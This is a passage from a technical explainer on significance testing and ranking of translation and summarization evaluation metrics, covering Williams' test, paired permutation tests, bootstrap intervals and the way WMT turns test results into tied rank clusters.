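One might compute a 95% confidence interval around each evaluator's correlation and check whether the intervals overlap. But both correlations use the same human scores for the same outputs, so their errors are related. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who compare evaluators of image captions in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, point out that an easy draw of images helps both evaluators, and that separate intervals ignore this. The uncertainty of the difference depends on how far the two errors move together:

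$$\text{Var}(r_X - r_Y) = \text{Var}(r_X) + \text{Var}(r_Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_X, r_Y)$$

Suppose two evaluators correlate with the human scores at 0.90 and 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.04. Their 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 0.82 to 0.98 and from 0.77 to 0.93. If the errors in the two correlations were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.057, and a gap of 0.05 would be weak evidence that the first evaluator is better. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.018, and the same gap is nearly three times its standard error.

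It is also a mistake to prefer one evaluator because its correlation differs significantly from zero and the other's does not, as Graham and Baldwin (2014) warn in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*. With 14 systems, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to differ significantly from zero in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. An evaluator at 0.54 passes and one at 0.52 fails, but that doesn't show that the first is better.

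Separate confidence intervals can also make differences look more certain than they are. *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham and Liu, 2016) examined the intervals that WMT used to publish. The organisers had resampled the human judgments but kept the set of systems fixed, so the intervals covered only the uncertainty in the human scores. For the evaluator DREEM, which had a correlation of 0.883 over 15 English–Czech systems, the published interval extended 0.006 below the estimate, while the standard method's interval extended 0.206 below it. Some published intervals for Czech–English, which had only five systems, extended above 1, the highest possible correlation.

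In the 2015 German–English data, a reader who treated non-overlapping intervals as proof of a difference would have found 91 differences that a proper analysis did not confirm. WMT had never recommended interpreting the intervals this way, but Graham and Liu thought readers were likely to do so.

### Williams' test

Graham and Baldwin proposed a test from 1959, due to the statistician Evan Williams, that takes the dependence into account. It needs three Pearson correlations: $r_{XZ}$ and $r_{YZ}$ between each evaluator and the human scores, and $r_{XY}$ between the two evaluators. With $n$ systems, the test statistic is

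$$t = \frac{(r_{XZ} - r_{YZ})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{XY})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_{XZ}+r_{YZ})^2}{4}(1-r_{XY})^3}}$$

where

$$K = 1 - r_{XY}^2 - r_{XZ}^2 - r_{YZ}^2 + 2\,r_{XY}\,r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}$$

If the two true correlations are equal, $t$ approximately follows a t-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with 14 systems and a gap of 0.07.

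| $r_{XZ}$ | $r_{YZ}$ | $r_{XY}$ | $t$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

A difference between two evaluators is easier to establish when their scores are more alike, because chance variation in the sample then affects both correlations more similarly. A test for independent samples would give 0.14 for both of the first two rows. The third row shows that the same gap is harder to establish when both correlations are lower.

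Graham and Baldwin applied the test to evaluators from the 2012 contest in seven language pairs. On a given language pair, only 34% of the evaluators were significantly better than BLEU, and none was better on all seven. The share of evaluator pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% for Czech–English to 82% for English–French. On Spanish–English, TERRORCAT had the highest correlation but was not significantly better than the next four evaluators. Until then, papers that introduced a new evaluator had rarely tested whether its advantage over BLEU could be due to chance.

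WMT adopted Williams' test for its system-level comparisons. Graham and colleagues extended it to single translations in 2015, using the number of translations as the sample size $n$. On the Spanish–English data from 2013, no evaluator correlated significantly better with human judgments than METEOR (0.484), NLEPOR (0.483) or SENTBLEU-MOSES (0.465).

A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value because it also shows how large the difference might be. Graham and Liu recommend a method for dependent correlations that the statistician Guang Yong Zou published in 2007. On the German–English data, the best evaluator, UPF-Cobalt, had a correlation of 0.981, and METEOR-WSD had 0.953. The interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.123, so UPF-Cobalt was significantly better, though possibly by very little. chrF3 had a correlation of 0.956, and the interval for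 its difference from UPF-Cobalt ran from −0.001 to 0.114. That interval includes zero, so the difference was not significant.

Williams' test assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a dozen systems when one of them is very bad. In Graham and Baldwin's Spanish–English data, TERRORCAT and another evaluator, AMBER, had the same Spearman correlation but Pearson correlations of 0.971 and 0.881. The difference came largely from the system with the lowest human score. In their 2021 paper on summarization, Deutsch and colleagues found that neither the human nor the automatic scores in their datasets were normal in general. They also considered it unclear whether the test applies to a correlation averaged over inputs.

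The formula is also limited to Pearson's $r$. It has no counterpart for pairwise accuracy, tie-calibrated accuracy or SPA, so WMT needed another test when it changed its statistics.

### The paired permutation test

Deutsch and colleagues proposed a test that works with any agreement statistic. Its null hypothesis is that evaluator X agrees with the human scores no better than evaluator Y does. If it made no difference which evaluator a score came from, swapping scores between the two at random would often produce a gap as large as the real one. The test checks how often this happens:

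1. Standardise each evaluator's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Otherwise, a score of 85 from one evaluator could end up next to a score of 0.85 from the other.
2. Compute the real difference in agreement, $\delta = r(X, Z) - r(Y, Z)$. Here $r$ can be any agreement statistic at either level.
3. Go through the score matrices and toss a coin for each output. On heads, swap the scores that X and Y gave to that output. The human scores stay where they are.
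4. Compute the difference in agreement again for the two shuffled evaluators.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, usually 1,000. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the shuffled difference is at least as large as $\delta$.

The number of possible swaps is usually far too large to try them all, which is why the test takes a random sample. In the pseudocode of Deutsch and colleagues, only shuffled differences strictly larger than $\delta$ count, so the p-value can be zero. Gao and colleagues, who use a permutation test to compare translation systems, include equal differences and add one to both the count and the number of repetitions:

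$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\delta_s \geq \delta\}}{k + 1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of repetitions and $\delta_s$ is a difference computed from shuffled data. The added one counts the real data, which are also a possible arrangement. With 1,000 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.001.

The test doesn't require normally distributed scores, but it does assume that, under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. Thompson and colleagues, who use the same kind of test to compare systems inside SPA, call this exchangeability. When the test compares two averages, swapping two scores reverses the sign of their difference, so Gao and colleagues state the assumption as one of symmetry, meaning that the differences must be as likely to fall a given distance above their true mean as below it.

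### What to swap

Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to choose which scores to swap. One can toss a coin for each output, toss a coin for each system and swap all of its scores together, or toss a coin for each input and swap the scores of all its outputs. The choice determines how many arrangements are possible and which new data the result is meant to apply to. The table gives the number of arrangements for $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, and for a test with 3 systems and 4 inputs.

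| Scheme | Swapped together | Arrangements | With 3 systems and 4 inputs | Smallest possible p-value | Meant to generalise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERM-SYSTEMS | All scores of a system | $2^N$ | 8 | 0.125 | New systems, same inputs |
| PERM-INPUTS | All scores for an input | $2^M$ | 16 | 0.0625 | New inputs, same systems |
| PERM-BOTH | Nothing; each output separately | $2^{NM}$ | 4,096 | 0.0002 | New systems and new inputs |

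The real arrangement is always counted, so the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of arrangements. With three systems, swapping whole systems can never give a p-value below 0.05, however much better one evaluator is. Some story and dialogue datasets have only five systems, which allow 32 arrangements, and only the most extreme of these gives a p-value below 0.05. Fourteen systems allow 16,384 arrangements, which is enough.

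The earlier worked example has exactly 3 systems and 4 inputs. Evaluator Y ordered all 12 pairs of same-input translations correctly, and X only 3. To test whether Y is better, one can go through every arrangement and count those in which the first shuffled evaluator gets at least nine more pairs right than the second:

| Scheme | Arrangements with a gap of nine or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PERM-SYSTEMS | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
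| PERM-INPUTS | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| PERM-BOTH | 32 of 4,096 | 0.008 |

PERM-INPUTS has two such arrangements because X and Y both get every pair on input 1 right, so swapping their scores for that input changes nothing. The difference is significant only under PERM-BOTH. This is odd because PERM-BOTH is supposed to support the broadest conclusion, yet three systems and four inputs provide very little evidence about other systems and inputs.

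### How well the methods work

Deutsch and colleagues ran two simulations on summarization data, one for confidence intervals and one for significance tests. They computed the intervals with the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the correlation on each of many such datasets, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. As with the permutation test, one can resample the systems, the inputs or both.

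They tested these intervals with the same split-half check as the Fisher transformation. The table gives the share of 1,000 random splits in which the interval from one half contained the correlation in the other. The correlations are Pearson's $r$ for QAEval, an evaluator that checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference summary. TAC'08 contains summaries that each cover several documents. The other two datasets contain summaries of single news articles, with human scores collected by Fabbri and colleagues and by Bhandari and colleagues.

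| Method | TAC'08, systems | TAC'08, by input | Fabbri, systems | Fabbri, by input | Bhandari, systems | Bhandari, by input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bootstrap, inputs only | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Bootstrap, both | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

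Deutsch and colleagues took 0.95 as the target and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs gives the best intervals. At the system level, resampling only the inputs did worst, which indicates that the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

The target of 0.95 is right for predicting the correlation on another dataset of the same size. It is too high for a confidence interval around the true correlation, because the correlation in the other half has its own error. If both errors are roughly normal and equally large, a correct 95% interval contains the other half's correlation about 83% of the time. By that standard, the 0.82 on TAC'08 is almost exactly right, the 0.98 on Fabbri's data indicates that the interval is too wide, and the Fisher transformation does well at the system level on two of the three datasets. Resampling only the inputs gives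 intervals that are too narrow at both levels by either standard.

The second simulation measured power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. Nobody knows for certain which of two real evaluators is better, so Deutsch and colleagues made one worse on purpose. They compared ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, with a variant that uses only a random fraction of the summary's words. On Fabbri's data, which has 16 systems and 100 inputs, they repeated this 1,000 times for each of several fractions.

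PERM-BOTH had the highest power at both levels. At the system level, Williams' test and a bootstrap test that resampled both systems and inputs almost never detected the difference. Deutsch and colleagues think Williams' test failed because ROUGE correlates only modestly with the human scores, at about 0.6 for systems. On the German–English data of WMT 2019, where the evaluators' correlations average 0.9, Williams' test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of evaluators. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only 3. They advise against using Williams' test for summarization but expect it to do better in translation.

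However, the simulation shows only how often each test detects a real difference, not how often it reports a difference between two equally good evaluators. High power is an advantage only if such false positives are rare.

### Is anything better than ROUGE?

ROUGE is the standard evaluator for summaries, and researchers have proposed many newer ones as improvements. Deutsch and colleagues applied both of their methods to ROUGE and its competitors. When they resampled both systems and inputs, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08. On Fabbri's data it ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs. They don't think the true value is near either end, but the interval is too wide to rule out much.

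Nearly all the evaluators' intervals overlapped, yet PERM-BOTH still found significant differences. On TAC'08 and Fabbri's data, QAEval and BERTScore came out best at the system level, and the test could not separate them from each other. For single summaries, BERTScore was significantly better than every other evaluator. None of the rest consistently beat all the versions of ROUGE. (Deutsch is also one of QAEval's developers.)

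On Bhandari's data, by contrast, the ROUGE versions did well, and the test favoured S3, a trained evaluator that uses ROUGE scores as part of its input. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of how the summaries were selected. Fabbri and colleagues picked summaries at random, whereas Bhandari and colleagues picked them to cover a wide range of automatic scores, which probably made good and bad ones easier to tell apart. A significant result on one dataset may therefore not hold on another, even when both contain summaries of the same kind of news article.

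### WMT25 and early stopping

WMT25 used PERM-BOTH for every pair of evaluators, with up to 1,000 repetitions and a significance threshold of 0.05. The 48 evaluators form 1,128 pairs, so testing them all on one language pair at one level could take more than a million shuffles. SPA requires even more computation because its agreement statistic is itself based on p-values from another permutation test.

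To save time, Lavie and colleagues ran the repetitions in blocks of 100. After each block, they computed the p-value from all the repetitions so far and stopped if it was below 0.02 or above 0.50. Otherwise, they ran another block for that pair, up to a total of 1,000 repetitions.

They took the idea from Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), who developed it in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* for a different purpose, to reduce the number of human judgments needed to compare two translation systems. If one system is clearly better after a third of the planned judgments, collecting the rest wastes money. But checking the p-value repeatedly and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 produces too many false alarms, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. Wei and colleagues therefore plan exactly three checks and require a p-value below 0.0221 at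 each, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. They also stop if the p-value is above 0.5, since such a comparison is unlikely to become significant. This second rule can't cause false alarms, but it makes the test miss some small differences.

The procedure was tested on Microsoft's collection of 4,004 comparisons between systems by drawing at random from the existing judgments. It needed 990 judgments on average to detect as many differences as a fixed evaluation with 1,200, or 18% fewer.

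Stopping a permutation test early carries a different risk, which is that the first 100 shuffles are unrepresentative. More human judgments add evidence, but more shuffles only give a more precise estimate of a p-value that the data have already determined. Suppose the exact p-value is 0.06, just short of significance. WMT's procedure stops after the first 100 shuffles with a significant result if at most one shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, which happens about 1.5% of the time. Without early stopping, the estimate from all 1,000 shuffles still falls below 0.05 about 8% of the time. Early stopping therefore adds little to the existing error, and both errors affect only pairs close to the threshold.

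### Is it the right null hypothesis?

Users want to know which evaluator will agree better with people on their own systems and texts. The permutation test addresses a narrower hypothesis, that the two evaluators' scores are interchangeable. Two evaluators can be equally good without having interchangeable scores. One might make many small errors and the other a few large ones, or one might give whole-number grades while the other never gives the same score twice. Standardising the scores equalises their mean and spread but not the shape of their distributions. Shuffling then produces mixtures that behave like neither original evaluator, and it is unclear how well the gaps between these mixtures represent the gaps that chance would produce between the real evaluators.

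PERM-BOTH has a more serious problem if the aim is to generalise to new systems. As Deutsch and colleagues describe it, the test swaps systems first and then inputs. The first swap has no effect, because the second gives every output its own coin toss, which makes all arrangements equally likely anyway. PERM-BOTH therefore treats each score as independent of the evaluator's other scores for the same system, which is wrong for any evaluator biased for or against particular systems.

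Suppose two equally good evaluators in the earlier noise-and-bias model have unrelated biases, each with a spread of 5 points, and noise of 30 points per output. Over 400 inputs, their average scores for the same system typically differ by about 7.4 points, mostly because of bias. PERM-BOTH swaps about half of the individual scores between them, so each shuffled evaluator has about half of each original's bias, and the shuffled averages differ by about 2.2 points. With 10,000 inputs, the original averages differ by about 7.1 points and the shuffled averages by about 0.4.

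The shuffled evaluators are thus much more alike than two real evaluators of equal quality would be. If one evaluator's biases happen to suit the 14 systems in the test, it can get a very small p-value even if it is no better on systems in general, and more inputs make this more likely. PERM-SYSTEMS avoids the problem because it moves each system's bias as a whole. This difference also explains why only PERM-BOTH gave a significant result in the example with three systems.

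PERM-BOTH therefore seems a reasonable test of whether an evaluator's lead on these particular systems is more than noise in the individual scores. That may be enough to decide a contest, but a significant result is weaker evidence that the lead will hold on next year's systems. Testing that would require resampling or swapping whole systems, and the bootstrap's near-zero power in the simulation suggests that 16 systems may be too few.

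Graham and Liu tried to get around the shortage of systems by constructing hybrids. They took two systems at a time and picked the translation of each sentence at random from one or the other. A hybrid's human score is the average of the scores its sentences already have. They made 10,000 hybrids from the 12 Spanish–English systems of 2012. With the original 12 systems, the confidence interval for TERRORCAT's lead over the next evaluator ran from −0.019 to 0.155. With the hybrids, it ran from 0.028 to 0.030, and all but one of the pairs of evaluators differed significantly. Ten separate sets of 10,000 hybrids produced the same ranking of evaluators.

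But the hybrids only reuse translations from the 12 systems. Each hybrid combines one of 66 pairs of systems, and an evaluator that overrates a system also overrates the hybrids made from it. Making 100,000 hybrids would narrow the intervals further without adding any human judgments. The narrow intervals and repeated rankings therefore show that the sampling of hybrids is stable, but not that TERRORCAT would keep its lead on new systems.

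Zhang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which doesn't assume exchangeability. They draw images at random with replacement, keep all the captions of each drawn image together, and compute the difference between two evaluators for each resample. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the test set can separate the two evaluators, at least before correcting for the number of comparisons. Because only the images vary, the result applies to new images with similar captions but not to a new captioning system. Resampling the test data also doesn't capture variation from training. They found that retraining an evaluator with a different random seed can change its result by more than the gap between two competing evaluators, so they train each one three times and average the results.

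Non-significant results also need careful interpretation. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) used PERM-BOTH to test whether training Prism on human scores improves it. Agreement on single translations rose significantly, with Kendall's $\tau$ increasing from 0.193 to 0.253 on English–German news, but the change in system-level pairwise accuracy was not significant. Vamvas and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of pairwise accuracy. That may be part of the reason, but average accuracy over three language pairs was 77.0% before training and 77.1% after, so there was hardly any gain to detect.

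Wei and colleagues suggest working out the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect. In Microsoft's English–French comparisons, for example, the human evaluation could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points, but half of the observed differences were 1.2 points or less, so most of those comparisons could not identify a winner. The same can happen when two evaluators are close and the test covers only a dozen systems. The lack of a significant difference is then no evidence that the evaluators are equally good.

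## How do the test results become ranks and tied clusters?

The significance tests give a yes-or-no result for each pair of evaluators. The full results are hard to read, since the 45 evaluators that WMT25 ranked on its 14 main language pairs form 990 evaluator pairs. WMT therefore condenses the results into ranks, and evaluators with the same rank form a cluster. This loses information, and two evaluators with different ranks don't always differ significantly.

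### The WMT procedure

Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, describe a procedure that WMT used again in 2025:

1. Sort the evaluators by agreement with the human scores, highest first, and give rank 1 to the top one.
2. Go down the list, giving each evaluator the same rank as the one above it, until one differs significantly from an evaluator already in the cluster.
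3. Give that evaluator the next rank, start a new cluster with it, and carry on from there.

Ranks are numbered consecutively even when evaluators tie, so an evaluator's rank can differ from its position in the list. In the WMT25 system-level ranking, the seventh to tenth evaluators in the list all have rank 4.

The WMT23 results imply that step 3 compares each evaluator only with those in the current cluster. Both WMT reports are ambiguous about this. They say that a new rank starts with the first evaluator that differs from any "visited so far", which could include members of earlier clusters. Under that reading, each of the 31 evaluators below XCOMET-Ensemble would have started a new cluster, because XCOMET-Ensemble was significantly better than all of them, but the next four evaluators share rank 2.

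Take four invented evaluators with agreement of 0.85, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.74. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every difference between two evaluators has a standard error of 0.024. A gap of about 0.04 or more is then significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test. The p-values are:

| | B (0.83) | C (0.80) | D (0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.85) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B (0.83) | | 0.11 | 0.00 |
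| C (0.80) | | | 0.01 |

A gets rank 1. B doesn't differ significantly from A, so it also gets rank 1. C differs significantly from A, so it starts rank 2. D differs significantly from C, so it starts rank 3. B and C have different ranks even though the test found no significant difference between them.

Freitag and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, as do Lavie and colleagues in the WMT25 report. They explain that the algorithm is greedy, meaning it settles each evaluator's rank in turn and never revisits it. Freitag and colleagues also call the clustering "ad hoc".

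### Why no set of clusters fits

The problem arises because "not significantly different" isn't transitive. Suppose evaluators A and B are too close to separate, and so are B and C, but the two small gaps add up to one large enough to detect. If each evaluator gets one rank, then ranks can't be shared only by evaluators that aren't significantly different and also by all such evaluators, because B would have to share a rank with both A and C while A and C had different ranks.

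The procedure starts at the top, so it resolves the conflict in favour of the higher-scoring neighbour. Applying the same rule from the bottom would group B with C and put A and D each in a cluster of its own. The ranks also depend on which evaluators are included. Without A, evaluators B and C would share rank 1, although neither has changed.

Evaluators with the same agreement can be in different clusters. One WMT23 test measured pairwise accuracy over 249 pairs of translation systems from three language pairs. Four evaluators had an accuracy of 0.904, or 225 correct pairs, but CometKiwi and Calibri-COMET22 got rank 1 while MaTESe and docWMT22CometDA got rank 2.

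Two evaluators with equal accuracy can't differ significantly, so one of the pair in rank 2 must have differed from an evaluator with higher accuracy, such as GEMBA-MQM, which had the highest at 0.944. If that member of the pair had come first among the four evaluators with equal accuracy, it would have started rank 2 and the other three would have joined it. The arbitrary order of the four equal scores therefore decided whether CometKiwi was among the winners.

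### A shared rank does not show equality

A and B share rank 1 in the invented example, but they may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them (A minus B) runs from −0.027 to 0.067, so B could be slightly better than A, or A could be better by more than the 0.05 that separates it from C. WMT doesn't test whether two evaluators are practically equal. Such a test would first set the largest difference that counts as negligible, say 0.02, and then check whether the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

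Large clusters often result from a lack of data. On English–German at WMT23, the same 32 evaluators formed 6 clusters when ranked by system-level Pearson's $r$ and 19 when ranked by segment-level Pearson's $r$. Freitag and colleagues attribute the large system-level clusters to the limited number of translation systems.

A very small difference can be significant if the two evaluators give nearly the same scores. At WMT25, COMET-22 and an entry called baseCOMET both had a system-level agreement of 0.709, but COMET-22 was in rank 9 and baseCOMET in rank 10. The only other member of rank 9 was MetricX-25, with 0.711. Since baseCOMET was the first evaluator in rank 10, it must have differed significantly from one of these two, and the gap was at most about 0.003, allowing for rounding.

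In the same ranking, Qwen2.5-7B (0.667) and SEGALE-QE (0.654) share rank 12 despite a gap of 0.013. The number of ranks between two evaluators therefore does not reliably show how far apart their scores are.

### Twenty clusters or ten

The clusters also depend on the agreement statistic. Lavie and colleagues ranked the 45 evaluators at WMT25 twice on the same data, once by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and once by ordinary pairwise accuracy. The two statistics gave nearly the same values, differing by at most 0.013 for 42 of the evaluators. But SPA produced 20 clusters and pairwise accuracy only 10. The table shows some of the evaluators near the top:

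| Evaluator | SPA | Rank | Pairwise accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.849 | 1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.839 | 1 |
| Command A | 0.812 | 3 | 0.813 | 2 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.795 | 3 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.783 | 3 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 5 | 0.780 | 3 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 6 | 0.767 | 3 |

BLEU is two ranks below chrF with SPA but shares its rank with pairwise accuracy, even though the gap between their scores is almost as large (0.016, compared with 0.019 with SPA). SPA also separated more evaluators in earlier experiments by Thompson and colleagues, probably because it varies less by chance.

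A rank therefore means little without the total number of clusters. UvA-MT has rank 20 by SPA and rank 10 by pairwise accuracy, but it is last in both rankings.

More clusters are useful only if the significance tests are sound, and WMT has used at least one shortcut that may create too many. Tie-calibrated accuracy fits a tie threshold to each evaluator, so a proper permutation test must fit two new thresholds after every shuffle. To save time at WMT23, Freitag and colleagues fitted each threshold only once, marked every pair of translations as correctly or incorrectly ordered, and swapped these marks between the evaluators. They found this a reasonable proxy for the full test. But each translation belongs to many pairs, and swapping each pair's marks separately ignores this overlap. This probably makes the shuffled differences in accuracy too small, which makes the p-values too small.

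### 990 comparisons

A threshold of 0.05 is meant to limit false positives in a single test. If all 45 evaluators at WMT25 were equally good, we would still expect about 50 of the 990 tests (5%) to show a significant difference.

The actual number would probably be closer to 99. WMT computes its rankings with mt-metrics-eval, a toolkit from Google. For each pair of evaluators, the toolkit runs a one-sided test of whether the one with the higher agreement is better, so the direction of the test depends on the result. If two evaluators are equally good, either can come out ahead by luck, and each has a 5% chance of a lead large enough to count as significant, which makes the false alarm rate about 10% per pair. A threshold of 0.025 would bring it back to 5%.

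WMT doesn't appear to correct for the number of comparisons. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 report includes a correction in its description of the ranking procedure. The toolkit's command-line program has an option for the significance threshold (0.05 by default) but none for a correction.

A false significant difference between two evaluators can start a new cluster, which may lower the rank of every evaluator further down the list. Sorting adds to the problem, because some evaluators are near the top or bottom partly by chance.

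Suppose 45 evaluators are equally good and their measured agreement with human judgments differs only by chance, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal standard deviation. The best and worst will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations apart, while a gap of 2.3 is enough for a significant difference. By this rough calculation, WMT's procedure would nearly always divide the evaluators into at least two clusters, and sometimes three. About half would share rank 1, and the rest would rank lower only by chance.

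Chance of this kind could easily explain some of the cluster boundaries at WMT25, but it can't explain 20 clusters, so most of the separation must have another cause.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00005 for 990 tests. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but it would miss many real differences. It would also require far more computation, because reaching a p-value of 0.00005 would take nearly 20,000 shuffles per pair instead of 1,000. WMT's early stopping is a further obstacle because it ends many tests after 100 shuffles, when a p-value of 0.01 is still hard to tell from one of 0.00001.

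Controlling the false discovery rate seems more suitable. This limits the expected share of false results among all the differences declared significant, usually to 5%. In the standard method, due to Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, one sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The first $i$ differences then count as significant. If 800 of the 990 pairs pass, the threshold is about 0.04, so the correction makes little difference when most evaluators really do differ. The p-values have to be two-sided, so one would first double those from the toolkit. PERM-BOTH does not account for biases towards particular systems, and no such correction fixes that.

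### Other ways to show uncertain ranks

WMT uses a stricter rule for translation systems. In the WMT23 table of human scores, Freitag and colleagues draw a line between two groups only where every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. This gives each line a clear meaning but produces fewer lines, and systems of very different quality can share a group if a long chain of small differences connects them.

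A compact letter display, common in biology and agriculture, is one alternative that lets an evaluator belong to more than one cluster. Each evaluator gets one or more letters, and two evaluators differ significantly exactly when they have no letter in common. When two evaluators differ significantly from each other but not from a third, the third gets both of their letters.

Another option is to report a range of possible ranks. If $b_i$ evaluators are significantly better than evaluator $i$, and $w_i$ of the $n$ evaluators are significantly worse, the range is

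$$b_i + 1 \;\text{ to }\; n - w_i$$

Applied to the invented example, these methods give:

| Evaluator | Agreement | WMT rank | Group under the stricter rule | Letters | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | a | 1–2 |
| B | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | a, b | 1–3 |
| C | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | b | 2–3 |
| D | 0.74 | 3 | 2 | c | 4 |

The letters reproduce all six test results. The ranges lose some detail but are easier to understand, and they show that B's position is the least certain.

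These ranges use uncorrected tests, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be well above 5%. With a Bonferroni correction for six two-sided tests, a gap has to reach about 0.063 to be significant. Only A's and B's leads over D are that large. The ranges widen to 1–3 for A and B, 1–4 for C and 3–4 for D, so the tests no longer rule out C as the best of the four.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents software for computing confidence sets for ranks and applies it to the PISA ranking of countries by school performance. The paper distinguishes marginal sets from simultaneous ones. A marginal 95% set has a 95% chance of containing one particular item's true rank, while simultaneous 95% sets have a 95% chance of all containing their items' true ranks. The developer of one evaluator could report a marginal set, but a contest table meant for comparing all the evaluators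 needs simultaneous sets. The software can also compute a confidence set for the identities of the best few items, which would suit a contest well because many readers mainly want to know which evaluators could be the best.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) proposes a newer method for joint sets, which works out how the items would be ordered under different plausible values of the random noise in the data. The resulting set contains the complete true ranking with at least the chosen probability, even in small samples. That guarantee would be attractive with only a dozen translation systems, but the method needs a model of how the noise affects the data, which may be hard to specify for a statistic such as SPA.

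Critical difference diagrams, which Janez Demšar popularised in 2006 for comparing machine-learning classifiers, treat whole datasets as the data points. One ranks the $k$ competitors on each of $N$ datasets and places them along a line by their average rank. A bar connects competitors whose average ranks differ by less than

$$CD = q_{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q_{\alpha}$ is a constant that already allows for the number of comparisons. For ten evaluators and 14 language pairs at the 0.05 level, $q_{\alpha}$ is 3.164, and two average ranks must differ by at least 3.6 places. The bars can overlap, so B could be connected to both A and C.

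Unlike WMT's tests, this diagram shows whether one evaluator beats another consistently across language pairs, which is useful for someone who works with a language outside the contest. But it treats the language pairs as independent, although many share English source texts, and it ignores how large each difference is. Like WMT's ranks, an average rank changes when other evaluators enter or leave.

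### What a rank tells the reader

The evaluator with the highest agreement always gets rank 1, even if it is not significantly better than any other. The others in its cluster share rank 1 because the tests found no significant difference between them and the top evaluator, or between any two of them. They may be just as good, or there may have been too little data to show that they are worse. At WMT23, six evaluators shared rank 1 on pairwise accuracy, and the best of them ordered ten more pairs of systems correctly than the last two.

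The evidence is stronger for an evaluator alone in rank 1, because it must be significantly better than the runner-up. But its rank doesn't show that it is significantly better than everyone further down, since the procedure never uses those comparisons. Freitag and colleagues report them separately for XCOMET-Ensemble.

A difference of one rank is even weaker evidence about a particular pair. In the system-level ranking of WMT25, rank 3 contains Command A (0.812) and GEMBA-v2 (0.811), while rank 4 contains DeepSeek-V3 (0.797), YiSi-1 (0.791), Qwen3-235B (0.790) and chrF (0.789). The boundary shows only that DeepSeek-V3, the first member of rank 4, differs significantly from at least one member of rank 3. It doesn't show which one, or whether chrF is significantly worse than either.

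Anyone choosing between two evaluators should therefore look up the test result for that pair. The mt-metrics-eval toolkit prints these results next to the ranks, with ">" if an evaluator is significantly better than one further down the list and "=" if it is not. The reader can then judge from the size of the difference, ideally with a confidence interval, whether it matters.

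## How much does the ranking depend on the tasks chosen and the way they are averaged?

WMT measures agreement separately for each task, which is one language pair at one level (system or segment) with one agreement statistic, and then combines the results to name one overall winner each year. The overall ranking depends on which tasks the organisers include, how they weight them, and whether they average the evaluators' ranks or their agreement scores. The winner of WMT25 would have come first under nearly any split of weight between system-level and segment-level tasks, but the order of the next few evaluators would have changed.

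### The rules from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, WMT tested evaluators on news and TED talks in three language pairs. The winning clusters of evaluators differed between the two domains. The same translation systems had translated both kinds of text, so a change in systems could not explain the difference.

The 2022 contest also had three language pairs, but the organisers divided the human scores by domain, level and other criteria into 201 tasks. They gave each evaluator a cluster rank on every task and took a weighted average of the ranks. Many of these tasks shared the same human scores, so they provided much less evidence than 201 independent tasks would.

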